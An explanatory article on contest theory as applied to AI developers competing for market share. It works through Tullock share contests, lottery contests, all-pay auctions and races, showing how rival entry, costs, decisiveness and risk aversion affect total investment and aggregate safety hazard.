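# Number of Rival Developers, Total Investment and Risk in Contests for Market Share

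## What is a share contest, and how does it differ from a race?

Several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, develop large AI models and sell access to them. As long as no single company takes every customer, each one's share of the market depends on how much it has invested in its models compared with the others. Economists study situations like this with contest theory, a branch of game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose). In this theory, a contest is any situation in which parties spend resources to obtain a prize and cannot recover what they spend, whether or not they succeed.

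When another company enters the AI market, the effect on each company's spending and on total spending depends on the kind of contest, especially on whether the companies divide the prize or one of them takes all of it. The effect on risk also depends on the kind of contest, if a company can get ahead by taking less care.

The standard model comes from Gordon Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980, reprinted in 2001). Rent seeking means spending to capture a gain that already exists, such as a monopoly licence. Most contributors to the volume in which the paper appeared assumed that competitors would together spend the licence's full value fighting over it. Tullock objected that this need not happen, because the average cost of competing can differ from the cost of competing a little harder.

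Economists have since applied the model to much more than licences. Corchón's survey, *The theory of contests*, applies it to election campaigns, lawsuits, wars and bids to host the Olympic Games. It also separates contests that produce nothing of value to society, many of which a planner would want to stop, from contests that produce something useful, such as research and development, which a planner might subsidise. AI development is at least partly useful, so a rise in total spending on it is not in itself a loss.

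### Effort, shares and decisiveness

Effort is what a firm puts into the contest. For an AI developer it means the money spent on making models more capable: chips, data, electricity, salaries. A contest success function is the formula that turns everyone's efforts into shares of the prize or chances of winning it. Tullock's version gives firm i

share of firm i = x_i^r / Σ_j x_j^r

where x_i is the firm's own effort, the sum runs over all the firms including firm i, and r is the decisiveness of the contest, meaning how strongly it rewards a lead in effort. If nobody spends anything, the firms split the prize equally.

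Suppose two firms compete for a market worth $10 billion, and firm A spends $3 billion while firm B spends $1 billion. With r = 1, shares are proportional to spending, so A gets 75% of the market ($7.5 billion) and B gets 25% ($2.5 billion). With r = 2, A gets 90%, because 3² / (3² + 1²) = 9/10. With r = 0.5, A gets only about 63%, and with r = 0, spending makes no difference and each firm gets half. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) uses the terms "rich-rewarding" for r above 1 and "poor-rewarding" for r below 1. At any value of r, only the ratio of spending matters, so if both firms spent ten times as much, their shares would not change.

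*Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022) defines dissipation as the contestants' total cost of effort divided by the value of the prize. Firms A and B together spend $4 billion competing for a $10 billion market, so dissipation is 40%.

With r = 1, both A and B have a reason to change these amounts. B earns $1.5 billion after costs. If it doubled its spending to $2 billion while A stayed at $3 billion, its share would rise to 40% and its profit to $2 billion. If A cut its spending to $2 billion while B stayed at $1 billion, A's profit would rise from $4.5 billion to about $4.7 billion. These choices are therefore not a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices in which no firm can gain by changing only its own. Economists predict behaviour in a contest by finding the Nash equilibrium, and they work out the effect of one more rival by comparing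 the equilibria before and after it enters.

The formula assumes that a new entrant doesn't change the ratio between the incumbents' shares. If a third firm, C, joins A and B and spends $1 billion, then with r = 1 the shares become 60%, 20% and 20%. Both incumbents lose share, but A still has three times B's. Corchón calls this property consistency and finds it debatable. His counterexample is a league of three sports teams in which Team 1 always does better than Team 2 when they meet. Team 3 sometimes beats Team 1 but always loses to Team 2, and as a result Teams 1 and 2 each win the league half the time. Without Team 3, Team 1 always wins. A new AI developer could likewise take most of its customers from whichever incumbent it resembles, and the formula doesn't account for this.

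The simplest version of the model also fixes the size of the prize. In Corchón's general version, the prize can grow with the contestants' combined effort, which seems closer to a market that expands as products improve.

### Four kinds of contest

In a share contest, each firm is certain to receive part of the prize. With r = 1, firm A's $3 billion buys three quarters of the customers. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a work on games of resource allocation, recommends the proportional formula for market competition because rewards there are partial and rise smoothly with investment. Dickson and colleagues give other cases that a share contest fits better than a contest with one winner, such as groups lobbying over how public money is divided and firms competing for pollution allowances.

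A lottery contest uses the same proportional formula, but a firm's share of total effort equals its chance of winning the whole prize. Chowdhury, Mukherjee and Turocy (2019), in *That's the ticket*, liken this to a raffle in which each unit of effort buys a ticket and the owner of the one ticket drawn takes the prize. Firm A holds three quarters of the tickets, so it has a three-in-four chance of winning the whole $10 billion and otherwise gets nothing for its $3 billion.

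In an all-pay auction, the firm that spends the most is certain to win, and every firm pays for its effort, even the losers. Firm A would take the whole market against B, or against a rival that had spent $2.99 billion. Tullock's formula approaches this outcome as decisiveness (r) grows. At r = 10, A's share against B is already above 99.99%.

In a race model, only the first firm to finish collects the prize. The classic case is a patent race. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) describes patent races and Tullock contests as closely related models. Suppose that each firm's breakthrough arrives at random, at a rate proportional to its effort, with a rate of 0.3 a year for A and 0.1 a year for B. A then finishes first with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, the same as in the raffle.

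A race, however, also determines when someone wins. A and B will wait 2.5 years on average for the first breakthrough (1 divided by 0.4). If C joins with a rate of 0.1, the average wait falls to two years, even if A and B change nothing. An extra contestant has no such effect in a share contest, which has no finish to bring forward. Some race models leave out this random element, so the most capable team is certain to finish first, which makes them closer to an all-pay auction.

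People often call competition between AI companies a race without meaning that only one of them will be paid. Much of the theory about AI danger, however, uses race models in that strict sense, while companies that sell rival products side by side look more like contestants for market share.

### Why a certain share and a chance of everything can amount to the same thing

A share contest and a lottery contest seem very different to the firms in them. Under one condition, though, they lead to the same spending. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2018), in *Rent-seeking incentives in share contests*, put the two side by side. Write R for the prize, x for a firm's effort and φ for the result of the success function, and let u(z, x) be how well off the firm is when it receives z and spends x. Then

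share contest: u(φR, x)

lottery contest: φ · u(R, x) + (1 − φ) · u(0, x)

If the firm cares only about money received minus money spent, then u(z, x) = z − x, and both lines reduce to φR − x. For example, in the share contest firm A receives $7.5 billion, spends $3 billion and keeps $4.5 billion. In the lottery contest it makes $7 billion with probability 75% and loses $3 billion with probability 25%, which averages $4.5 billion. A's expected payoff is the same in both contests whatever A and its rivals spend, so A's best choice and the Nash equilibrium are also the same.

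Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2014, *Strategically equivalent contests*) call contests strategically equivalent if they produce the same best responses and hence the same equilibrium efforts. The equivalence holds even if the cost of effort rises faster than effort, because the cost enters both payoffs in the same way, but the value of the prize must be linear.

The share contest and the lottery contest are no longer equivalent when firms are risk averse. Suppose that firm A starts with $4 billion and values its final wealth by the square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. In the share contest it ends up with $8.5 billion for certain. In the lottery contest it has a three in four chance of ending up with $11 billion and otherwise ends up with $1 billion, which it values the same as a certain $7.5 billion or so. The uncertainty alone therefore lowers the value to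 A by about $1 billion. Because this loss depends on how much A spends, risk aversion changes the best amount to spend in the lottery contest. The best amount in the share contest stays the same, because without uncertainty the choice that gives the most wealth also gives the largest square root of wealth.

In a share contest with linear payoffs, effort always rises with the prize. But a bigger prize can reduce effort if a firm values its share of the prize separately from its costs and benefits less from each additional dollar it receives. *Contests with general preferences* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2016) gives an example in which a contestant benefits only from what it receives above some minimum, with diminishing returns. With two contestants, a minimum of $1 billion each and benefits that grow with the square root of the amount above that minimum, effort falls as the prize grows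 from $2 billion to $4 billion.

It is hard to say how much this matters for AI companies. The linear case is a reasonable starting point for a company that cares only about profit, because it values each dollar of revenue equally. A company that has borrowed heavily and whose survival depends on one generation of models probably does not value each dollar equally.

### Danger, and whose danger

Besides deciding how much to spend on capability, developers choose how careful to be, and being careful can lose them customers. Safety tests use staff and computing power that could have gone into improving the model, a delayed release gives rivals time, and restrictions on what a model will do make it less useful to some buyers. This is the safety-capability trade-off, in which putting more into safety leaves a firm with a weaker or later product. Some safety work avoids the trade-off because it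 also makes the product more reliable. Competition gives firms a reason to cut corners only when the trade-off exists.

The form of the contest affects how much a firm loses by moving money from capability to safety. Suppose firm A spends $3 billion on capability, its rival spends $2.8 billion, and A then moves $0.5 billion to safety. In a share contest with r = 1, A's market share falls from about 52% to 47%, which costs it a little under half a billion dollars in a $10 billion market. In an all-pay auction, A drops from first to second and loses the entire $10 billion.

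The prize-to-survival ratio is the value of the whole prize, here the market, divided by what a firm would lose in a disaster apart from the prize, such as its other businesses. If the market is worth $10 billion and those other losses come to $40 billion, the ratio is 0.25. If the market grows tenfold and the other losses stay the same, the ratio rises to 2.5, and a firm is more tempted to accept some danger for a larger share.

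Hazard here measures the danger of a disaster that hits every firm, whichever firm causes it. The hazards of different firms add up, and a total hazard of H leaves a probability of e^(−H) that no disaster happens. The formula is exponential because the chances of escaping independent dangers multiply, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. When hazard is small, it is nearly equal to the probability of disaster, so a hazard of 0.10 means a 9.5% chance.

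"More risk" can therefore mean that each firm takes less care, so hazard per firm rises, or that the world is in more danger, so total hazard rises. When another firm enters, hazard per firm can fall while total hazard rises. Suppose two firms each create a hazard of 0.10, for a total of 0.20 and about an 18% chance of disaster. If a third firm enters and all three take more care, creating a hazard of 0.08 each, the total rises to 0.24 and the chance of disaster to about 21%. If they were more careful still, at 0.06 each, the total would fall to 0.18, and the world would be safer than it was with two firms.

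Spending has the same ambiguity. If two firms spend $3 billion each and the arrival of a third leads all three to spend $2.5 billion each, spending per firm falls while total spending rises from $6 billion to $7.5 billion. Competition would appear to have reduced investment in one company's accounts but increased it in the industry total.

Adding up the firms' hazards makes sense in a share contest, because every firm releases its product. In a race where only the winner's system comes into use, the world faces only the winner's hazard. With three teams at 0.08 each, the total would be 0.08 instead of 0.24, and an extra team would add to the danger only by making the eventual winner less careful.

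## How does entry change spending in a share contest?

In the earlier example of a $10 billion market, firms A and B are in Nash equilibrium when each spends $2.5 billion. A short calculation gives this figure and shows how a third or tenth firm would change spending.

### Equal firms

Take n firms with the same costs, a prize of V and decisiveness r = 1. Write x for what one firm spends and S for what all its rivals spend together. The firm's profit is

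V · x / (x + S) − x

An extra dollar of spending brings in V · S / (x + S)² of revenue. This amount shrinks as x grows, so the firm does best if it keeps adding dollars until the last one brings in exactly a dollar:

V · S / (x + S)² = 1

When all the firms spend the same, S equals (n − 1)x and x + S equals nx. The equation then becomes V(n − 1) / (n²x) = 1, and so

spending per firm = V(n − 1) / n²

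total spending = V(n − 1) / n

profit per firm = V/n − V(n − 1)/n² = V/n²

Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, proved that the contest has no other equilibrium. For V = 100, which could stand for a market of $100 billion, the formulas give:

| Number of firms | Spending per firm | Total spending | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
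| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

A lone firm spends nothing because it already has every customer. Total spending rises with each entrant, but by less each time. The second firm adds 50, the third 16.7 and the fourth 8.3. The total approaches 100 without reaching it, since every firm still earns a small profit.

Spending per firm is highest with two firms because of how each firm responds to its rivals' spending. Solving the equation above for x gives x = √(V · S) − S. If the rivals spend 1 in total, the firm's best choice is 9, which gets it 90% of the market and leaves little more to win. If they spend 81, its best choice is again 9, because an extra dollar barely changes its share. The firm spends the most, 25, when its rivals also spend 25 in total, as happens in a two-firm market. With three firms, each faces rivals who together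 spend 44.4, so it cuts back to 22.2.

Incumbents cut their spending when a firm enters, which offsets part of what the entrant spends. When a third firm enters and spends 22.2, the other two each spend 2.8 less, so the total rises by 16.7. A tenth firm spends 9, but the nine incumbents cut 7.9 between them, so the total rises by only 1.1. In a market that already has many firms, entry mostly shifts spending from the incumbents to the entrant.

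### The cost of entering

The table takes the number of firms as given. Usually, though, a firm must pay a fixed cost F to take part, which is about the same whether it ends up with a large share or a small one. For an AI developer, F might cover a first cluster of chips and a research team. Another firm gains by entering as long as its profit V/n², where n includes the new firm, is at least F. Entry therefore stops at the largest whole number n that is no greater than √(V/F).

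With a prize of V = 100 and a fixed cost of F = 4 per firm, five firms enter. Each earns 4 before its fixed cost and nothing after. A sixth firm would earn 2.8 before paying its fixed cost of 4. The five firms spend 80 on competing and 20 on fixed costs, which uses up the whole prize.

The match is exact only when √(V/F) is a whole number. If F is 5, four firms enter and spend 75 on competing and 20 on fixed costs, leaving 5 as profit. Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, model firms that decide whether to enter one after another, each knowing how many have already entered. They find that when four firms enter, competing and fixed costs together always use up at least 91% of the prize. A market with only two firms can also leave almost no profit. If F is just under 25, a third firm stays out, and the two that enter spend 50 on competing and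 almost 50 on fixed costs.

Cheaper entry shifts spending from fixed costs to competing, while the total stays at 100. At F = 1, ten firms spend a total of 90 on competing and 10 on fixed costs. At F = 0.04, fifty firms spend a total of 98 on competing and 2 on fixed costs.

A larger market, unlike cheaper entry, can increase both the number of firms and the spending of each firm. If V grows from 100 to 400 while F stays at 4, the number of firms rises from five to ten and each firm's spending rises from 16 to 36. In the table, spending per firm fell as the number of firms rose because the market was the same size in every row. An industry in which both rise together is therefore consistent with the model, provided that the expected market is also growing.

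These figures also rely on firms judging their prospects correctly. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, suppose instead that each firm believes its effort counts for λ times as much as it really does. With costs like those above, each firm then spends

λ(n − 1)V / (λ + n − 1)²

Greater overconfidence lowers spending when λ is above n − 1 and raises it when λ is below n − 1. Two firms with λ = 2 each spend 22.2 instead of 25, because each thinks it is already well ahead. Five such firms also spend 22.2 each, instead of 16, and their total of 111 is more than the market is worth.

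Santos-Pinto and Sekeris also found that overconfidence always draws in more firms. In the example with F = 4, nine firms enter instead of five. Each expects a fifth of the market but gets a ninth, so it loses about 9 after spending 16 on competing and 4 on entry. Firms can be relied on to stop entering when profits run out only if they can tell when that happens.

### Unequal costs

Developers rarely have equal costs. One may have cheaper electricity, its own chips or a better training method. To allow for this, measure effort in units of capability instead of money, and let firm i pay c_i for each unit. If X is the total effort of all the firms, firm i gains from adding effort until V(X − x_i)/X² equals c_i. Rearranging this gives

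share of firm i = 1 − c_i · X / V

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. Cornes and Hartley (2000), in *Rentseeking by Players with Constant Absolute Risk Aversion*, call this the share function. It gives the share that a firm would have in an equilibrium with total effort X. The shares of all the firms must add up to 1, which determines the total:

X = V(n − 1) / Σc

where n counts the firms that take part and Σc is the sum of their unit costs. A firm takes part only if its unit cost is below V/X.

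In Cournot competition, a standard economic model, firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. Cornes and Hartley (2008), in *Risk aversion in symmetric and asymmetric contests*, point out that a contest of this type is equivalent to Cournot competition when buyers spend the same total amount at any price. V/X is then the price of a unit of effort. Firms whose costs are below the price produce, and entry pushes the price down.

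Two firms with a unit cost of 1 put in a total effort of 50, so the price is 2. If a third firm with a unit cost of 1.5 enters, total effort rises to 100 × 2/3.5, or 57.1. The two incumbents then have 43% of the market each and the entrant has 14%. Each incumbent's effort falls only from 25 to 24.5, but its profit falls from 25 to 18.4. The entrant's profit is about 2, so a fixed cost of just over 2 would keep it out. With a unit cost of 2 or more, it would stay out even without a fixed cost.

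An entrant that takes part always raises total effort. Before it arrives, the incumbents' shares add up to 1 at the existing total. The entrant would have a positive share at that total, which would bring the sum above 1. Every firm's share function falls as total effort rises, so the shares can add up to 1 again only at a higher total. This argument requires only that share functions slope downwards. The 2001 paper by Cornes and Hartley established this for constant or rising marginal costs, and Dickson and colleagues did so for a wide class of preferences in which the value of a further slice of the prize can depend on how much a firm already has. By the same argument, removing an active firm lowers total effort. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, showed that the exclusion principle, by which shutting out a strong bidder can raise the total in an all-pay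 auction, does not apply to the lottery contest.

Total spending is another matter, because a unit of effort now costs different firms different amounts. It follows from the share function that firm i spends V · s_i · (1 − s_i), where s_i is its share. Adding this up over all the firms gives

total spending = V · (1 − sum of squared shares)

The sum of squared shares is the Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to measure market concentration. Entry raises total spending only if it makes the market less concentrated. The entrant with a unit cost of 1.5 lowers concentration, so total spending rises from 50 to 61.2. If the entrant instead has a much better method and a unit cost of 0.2, it takes 82% of the market. Total effort then rises from 50 to 90.9, while total spending falls from 50 to 31.4. Someone who looked only at spending would conclude that competition had weakened,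 although the firms together were producing nearly twice as much capability.

Unequal costs also limit how many firms can survive. If low-cost firms have a cost of 1 and high-cost firms have a cost of 1.5, three low-cost firms are enough to push the price down to 1.5 and keep every high-cost firm out. If the high-cost firms' costs are only 10% higher, it takes eleven. In general, it takes at least c_high / (c_high − c_low) low-cost firms, so a small cost difference keeps high-cost firms out only when there are many low-cost firms.

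The effect of entry also depends on whether any rivals are as efficient as the leading firm. Suppose one firm has a unit cost of 1 and all its rivals have a unit cost of 2. As more rivals enter, the leader's share falls towards 50% but never below it, and total spending never exceeds 75% of the prize. The 2002 paper by Cornes and Hartley includes a similar example. It also shows that, by contrast, total spending approaches the whole prize as the number of firms tied for most efficient grows, however many weaker firms there are.

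### Rising marginal costs and decisiveness

In the calculations so far, every unit of effort costs a firm the same. If later units cost more, it is cheaper for many firms to put in a little effort each than for a few to put in a lot, so entry raises total effort for this reason too.

If x units of effort cost x², each extra unit of money buys less effort, and the contest is mathematically equivalent to one in which firms' spending has a decisiveness of 0.5. When decisiveness r is at most 1, n firms together spend a fraction r(1 − 1/n) of the prize V. With V = 100 and r = 0.5, two firms spend 25 in total and ten firms spend 45, and the total never exceeds 50, however many firms enter. But total effort grows without limit, from 7.1 with two firms to 21.2 with ten and 70.4 with a hundred.

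Cornes and Hartley regard this example as implausible because it implies that the first sliver of effort costs next to nothing. That assumption matters most when each firm's effort is small, as it is with a hundred firms. If effort costs x² + 2x instead, the cost of an extra unit starts at 2, and a hundred firms put in a total effort of 36 and spend 86. As more firms enter, total spending approaches 100, but total effort never reaches 50. Marginal cost rises in both versions, so whether total effort has a ceiling depends on what the first unit costs. The second version is a better guide to AI because no developer acquires its first bit of capability for nothing.

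Rising marginal costs also let more firms cover their fixed costs. When effort x costs x² and the fixed cost F is 4, thirteen firms enter, compared with five when costs are proportional to effort. The thirteen firms spend 46 on competing and 52 on fixed costs. With proportional costs, total fixed costs fall towards zero as F does. When effort costs x², they approach 50 instead, because the number of firms grows as quickly as F shrinks.

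When r is above 1, entry can stop even if there is no fixed cost. Cornes and Hartley proved that no more than r/(r − 1) equal firms can be active in equilibrium. At r = 1.5 the limit is three. When three firms are active, they spend 33.3 each, which uses up the whole prize, and a fourth stays out. In another equilibrium at the same r, only two firms are active. They spend 37.5 each and earn 12.5 each, but a third firm would lose money by joining them, because a small share of effort earns a much smaller share of the market. Less efficient firms can even divide the market while a more efficient one stays out, which cannot happen at r = 1.

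In such a market, total spending is hard to predict from the number of firms that could enter. Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2007), in *Crowding-out in productive and redistributive rent-seeking*, studied contests in which participants decide whether to enter before choosing their effort. They concluded that the usual result, that more potential participants use up more of the prize, holds only when the participants are relatively weak.

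### Risk aversion and the value of a slice

If firms care only about their final wealth, risk aversion changes spending in a lottery contest but not in a share contest. For the lottery contest, Cornes and Hartley found that identical, risk-averse contestants still each spend less as their number grows. An active entrant still raises total effort and lowers the incumbents' payoffs, provided that each contestant has only one share consistent with equilibrium at any given total effort. This condition holds, for example, for a contestant with logarithmic utility whose initial wealth is at least twice the prize.

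Without that condition, the number of active contestants may hardly affect the total. Cornes and Hartley give an example with ten identical contestants and a prize of 1. In one equilibrium, all ten spend 0.056, for a total of 0.56. In another, three spend 0.184 and the other seven spend nothing, for a total of 0.55. In their 2000 paper, Cornes and Hartley also cite work by Skaperdas and Gan in which adding identical players reduced total spending, and they treat this as an anomaly that constant risk aversion rules out.

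In large lottery contests, risk aversion keeps total spending below the prize however many contestants there are. Write u(w) for the value a contestant places on gaining w. As the number of contestants grows, total spending as a fraction of the prize approaches

[u(V) − u(0)] / (V · u′(0))

where u′(0) is the value of the first extra dollar. For contestants who value their final wealth by its square root, the limit is 83% if their initial wealth equals the prize and 94% if it is four times the prize. When contestants differ, those who mind risk more tend to drop out as the field grows, so the least cautious ones determine how much the whole contest spends. An industry with a few bold firms and many timid ones may therefore spend almost as much as if all were bold.

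Share contests have their own version of this problem, since a firm may value its first customers more than its later ones. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2020), in *Rent dissipation in share contests*, work out what happens when a slice of the prize worth z gives a firm a benefit v(z) that rises less than proportionally. If effort costs one dollar per unit, each firm spends

(n − 1)/n² · v′(V/n) · V

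which is the earlier formula multiplied by v′(V/n), the benefit of one more dollar to a firm with an equal share. An entrant makes everyone's slice smaller, and this makes each further dollar of revenue more valuable to the firms.

For example, suppose the market is worth $1 billion and a slice worth $z billion gives a firm a benefit of √z billion dollars. Each firm spends about $177 million when there are two firms, $192 million when there are three and $188 million when there are four, so the peak moves from two firms to three. More generally, if the benefit is z to the power α, spending per firm peaks at (1 + α)/α firms. This number is larger when α is smaller, meaning the benefit levels off faster.

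Total spending can also exceed the prize. In the same example, six firms spend $1.02 billion in total for a market worth $1 billion. They do this willingly because a dollar of revenue is worth more than a dollar to firms of that size. Dickson and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the overspending that often appears in laboratory contests, where prizes are small. It might also describe a young AI company that can raise capital once it has a foothold in the market, but it is less plausible for a large company that can easily do without a small market share.

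### A market that grows with effort

If the prize grows with total effort, as Corchón's general version of the model allows, even a monopolist invests. For example, if a market is worth 20√X, where X is total effort measured in money, a monopolist maximizes 20√X − X by spending 100, which creates a market worth 200.

With n equal firms, each firm's extra dollar takes customers from rivals, as before, and now also enlarges the market, though the firm receives only 1/n of that enlargement. In equilibrium, total spending X satisfies √X = 20(1 − 1/(2n)). Two firms spend 225 in total and create a market of 300, and four firms spend about 306 and create a market of 350. As n grows, total spending and the value of the market both approach 400. Entry still raises total spending, and spending per firm is again highest with two firms (112.5 each, against 100 for the monopolist). The second firm still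 causes the largest increase in total spending, but here the increase is from 100 to 225, whereas in a fixed market spending started from zero.

In *Rent-Seeking Contest When the Prize Increases with Aggregate Efforts*, Chung (1996) concluded that total effort is excessive even though each contestant's effort enlarges the prize for the others, which could in principle make the contest efficient. In the example, the second firm raises total spending by 125 but the value of the market by only 100. This comparison leaves out what customers gain beyond what they pay. If better AI models are worth much more to their users than the price, the additional spending could still be worthwhile.

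A new firm may also enlarge the market simply by serving customers whom nobody served before. A model by Leppälä (2021), in *A partially exclusive rent-seeking contest*, has this feature, although its subject is interest groups that lobby for different policies. Each contestant seeks its own prize of V and wins it if its performance is not too far behind the best. The rivals' efforts count against it only at a rate α between 0 and 1. With r = 1 each contestant spends

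α(n − 1)V / (α(n − 1) + 1)²

and α = 1 gives the standard formula. With α = 0.25 and V = 100, spending per contestant rises from 16 with two contestants to 24.5 with four and peaks at 25 with five. Five contestants spend 125 in total, but on average they win two and a half prizes worth 250. If AI developers serve partly different customers, a fifth developer could in the same way lead the other four to spend slightly more, whereas in a market of fixed size they would spend less.

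## How does entry change spending when the winner takes all?

In a share contest for a market worth 100, a third firm raises total spending from 50 to 66.7. The lottery contest gives the same figures if firms care only about expected profit. In an all-pay auction, where the firm that spends the most is certain to win, two equal firms spend a total of 100 on average, and a third firm does not change that average.

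### Why no fixed amount is stable

Suppose firms A and B compete for a market of 100 and each plans to spend 40. They would tie, split the market and earn 10 each. But A could spend 40.01 instead, win the whole market and earn almost 60. B would then want to spend 40.02, and so on. Once the amounts get close to 100, the firm that is behind does better to spend nothing. Its rival can then win with a tiny sum, and the outbidding starts again. No pair of fixed amounts is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

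Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, showed that an equilibrium exists if firms choose their spending at random, so that rivals don't know what they have to beat. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. When n equal firms all use the same strategy, the probability that a firm spends no more than x is

F(x) = (x/V)^(1/(n−1)), for x between 0 and V

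With two firms and V = 100, each firm is equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 100. If B behaves this way and A spends 30, A wins with probability 0.3, so its expected revenue is 30, the same as its spending. This holds for any amount up to 100, so A expects zero profit and cannot gain by changing its strategy. With three firms, each rival spends less than 30 with probability √0.3, or about 55%. Both rivals do so with probability 0.3, so A again expects zero profit.

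The strategy requires only that rivals cannot predict a firm's spending, not that the firm sets its budget at random. Spending may be unpredictable because it depends on private research results or on arguments inside the company. Hillman and Samet point out that equal firms following the same strategy will spend different amounts. A large gap in spending is therefore not, by itself, evidence that one firm has lower costs.

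### The same total, but a lower maximum

On average each firm spends V/n, so the expected total is V for any number of firms from two upwards. The expected highest amount does depend on the number of firms. All n firms spend no more than x with probability F(x)^n, which equals (x/V)^(n/(n−1)). The average of the highest amount is therefore nV/(2n − 1). For V = 100:

| Number of firms | Expected spending per firm | Expected total | Expected highest amount | Amount a firm stays below half the time |
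|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 66.7 | 50 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 100 | 60 | 25 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 55.6 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 52.6 | 0.2 |

When the third firm enters, the two incumbents each cut their average spending by 16.7, together exactly offsetting the 33.3 that the entrant spends. In the share contest, the incumbents cut only 5.6 between them, while the entrant spends 22.2.

The incumbents cut back mainly by making small bids more often. With ten firms, each one spends less than 0.2 half of the time, which is close to not competing, but occasionally spends nearly the full value of the market. If spending measures capability, the best product is on average less capable when there are more firms. The winner accounts for two thirds of all spending with two firms and slightly more than half with ten. The losers spend the rest, which is wasted unless someone can use what they built.

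With three or more firms, there are also equilibria in which the firms behave differently. Hillman and Samet described some in which certain firms never spend anything. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, found a continuous range of others. In one, two firms always compete, while the third stays out half of the time and otherwise spends at least 25. On average, the third firm spends 29.2 and the other two spend 35.4 each, which again adds up to 100. Baye and colleagues proved that the expected total equals the prize in every equilibrium with equal firms, but the expected highest amount spent by any one firm can vary. With three firms, it is 60 if all use the same strategy and 66.7 if one always stays out.

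Total spending in a single contest can be well above or below 100. Baye, de Vries and Kovenock (1999), in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, calculated how often the firms together spend more than the prize is worth. This happens half of the time with two firms, and the frequency falls toward 44% as the number of firms grows. Overspending in the share contest required a special reason, such as the overconfidence that Santos-Pinto and Sekeris study, but here it happens regularly even when firms judge their chances correctly. Firms that together spent more than their market turned out to be worth may therefore have made no mistake, although average spending over many contests would only equal the prize.

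Hillman and Samet also compare the all-pay auction with a war of attrition, in which firms keep paying until all but one have given up. Expected total spending is again V, whatever the number of firms. But in a war of attrition, a single firm can spend more than the market is worth, which never happens in the equilibrium of an all-pay auction.

### Minimum budgets, entry costs and caution

The constant total depends on firms being able to compete with very small amounts. Suppose instead that nobody can build a usable product for less than 10. Hillman and Samet show that firms then spend either nothing or at least the minimum, c, and that the expected total is

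V − (c^n / V)^(1/(n−1))

When c = 10 and V = 100, entry lowers total spending, from 99 with two firms to 94.4 with five and close to 90 with very many. Spending falls because firms stay out more often when they have more rivals. Each firm stays out 10% of the time when there are two firms and 56% when there are five, so the chance that nobody builds the product rises from 1% to 5.6%.

An entry cost paid before firms decide how much to spend has a much larger effect. Two equal firms in an all-pay auction each expect zero profit from competing, so a second entrant would expect to lose its entry cost, however small. If firms decide in turn, only one enters, and it takes the market while spending almost nothing on competing. By contrast, five firms enter a share contest with an entry cost of 4. An all-pay auction with several active firms is therefore plausible mainly when the firms have already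 paid their entry costs, expect to be stronger than their rivals, or underestimate the competition.

Risk aversion also lowers total spending. If each firm's initial wealth equals the prize and it values its final wealth by its square root, Hillman and Samet's formula for risk-averse contestants gives average total spending of about 91% of the prize with two firms and about 89% with a very large number of them.

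### How decisiveness connects the two forms

The all-pay auction is the limit of Tullock's formula as decisiveness (r) grows. Short of that limit, n equal firms that all choose fixed amounts still spend rV(n − 1)/n in total, as they do when r is at most 1, and each of them earns

V/n − rV(n − 1)/n² = V · [n − r(n − 1)] / n²

This profit is negative if r is above n/(n − 1), and a firm would then do better to spend nothing, which explains the earlier limit on the number of active firms. The highest possible r is 2 for two firms, 1.5 for three and 1.25 for five. For V = 100:

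| Decisiveness r | Total with two firms | Total with three firms | Most that entry can bring about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 33.3 | 50 |
| 1 | 50 | 66.7 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 62.5 | 83.3 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 (one firm stays out) | 100 |

When r is above 1, the more decisive the contest is, the fewer firms it takes for total spending to reach the value of the prize, and the less later entrants can add. At r = 1, entry beyond the first two firms can raise total spending by at most 50. At r = 1.5 it can add at most 25, all of it when the third firm enters, and at r = 2 it adds nothing. Entry also adds less when r is below 1 than when r = 1, but in that case it is because firms gain little by outspending one another.

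When r is above 2, two firms can no longer settle on fixed amounts, so they choose at random, as they do in the all-pay auction. In *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) found that the firms' expected total spending then equals the prize. In *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests*, Ewerhart (2014) showed that firms using the same strategy choose from infinitely many separate amounts, which get closer together near zero, rather than spreading their spending evenly over a range. For some values of r, the firms' total spending exceeds the prize more often than it does in the all-pay auction.

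For two equal firms, total spending rises with decisiveness until r reaches 2 and stays at 100 from there on. A market with r = 2 is still far from winner-take-all. A firm that spends 10% more than its only rival gets about 55% of the market, compared with 52% at r = 1. Two firms can therefore compete away all of a market's value while dividing it almost equally, and an observer could not tell from their similar market shares how little a third firm could add to total spending.

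### When a strong entrant lowers the total

When firms are unequal, the effect of entry in an all-pay auction depends on which firm enters. Suppose a market is worth 100 to firm A and 50 each to firms B and C. A might earn more from the same customers, or it might have lower costs. A firm that values a market at 50 and builds capability at half the usual cost chooses the same effort as a firm that values it at 100 and pays the usual cost.

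Neither B nor C will ever spend more than 50, so A never needs to spend more than that either. If C stays out, A's spending is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 50 and averages 25. B spends nothing half of the time and otherwise picks an amount between 0 and 50 in the same way, so it averages 12.5. The expected total is 37.5, which agrees with the formula in Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*:

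(v₁ + v₂) · v₂ / (2v₁)

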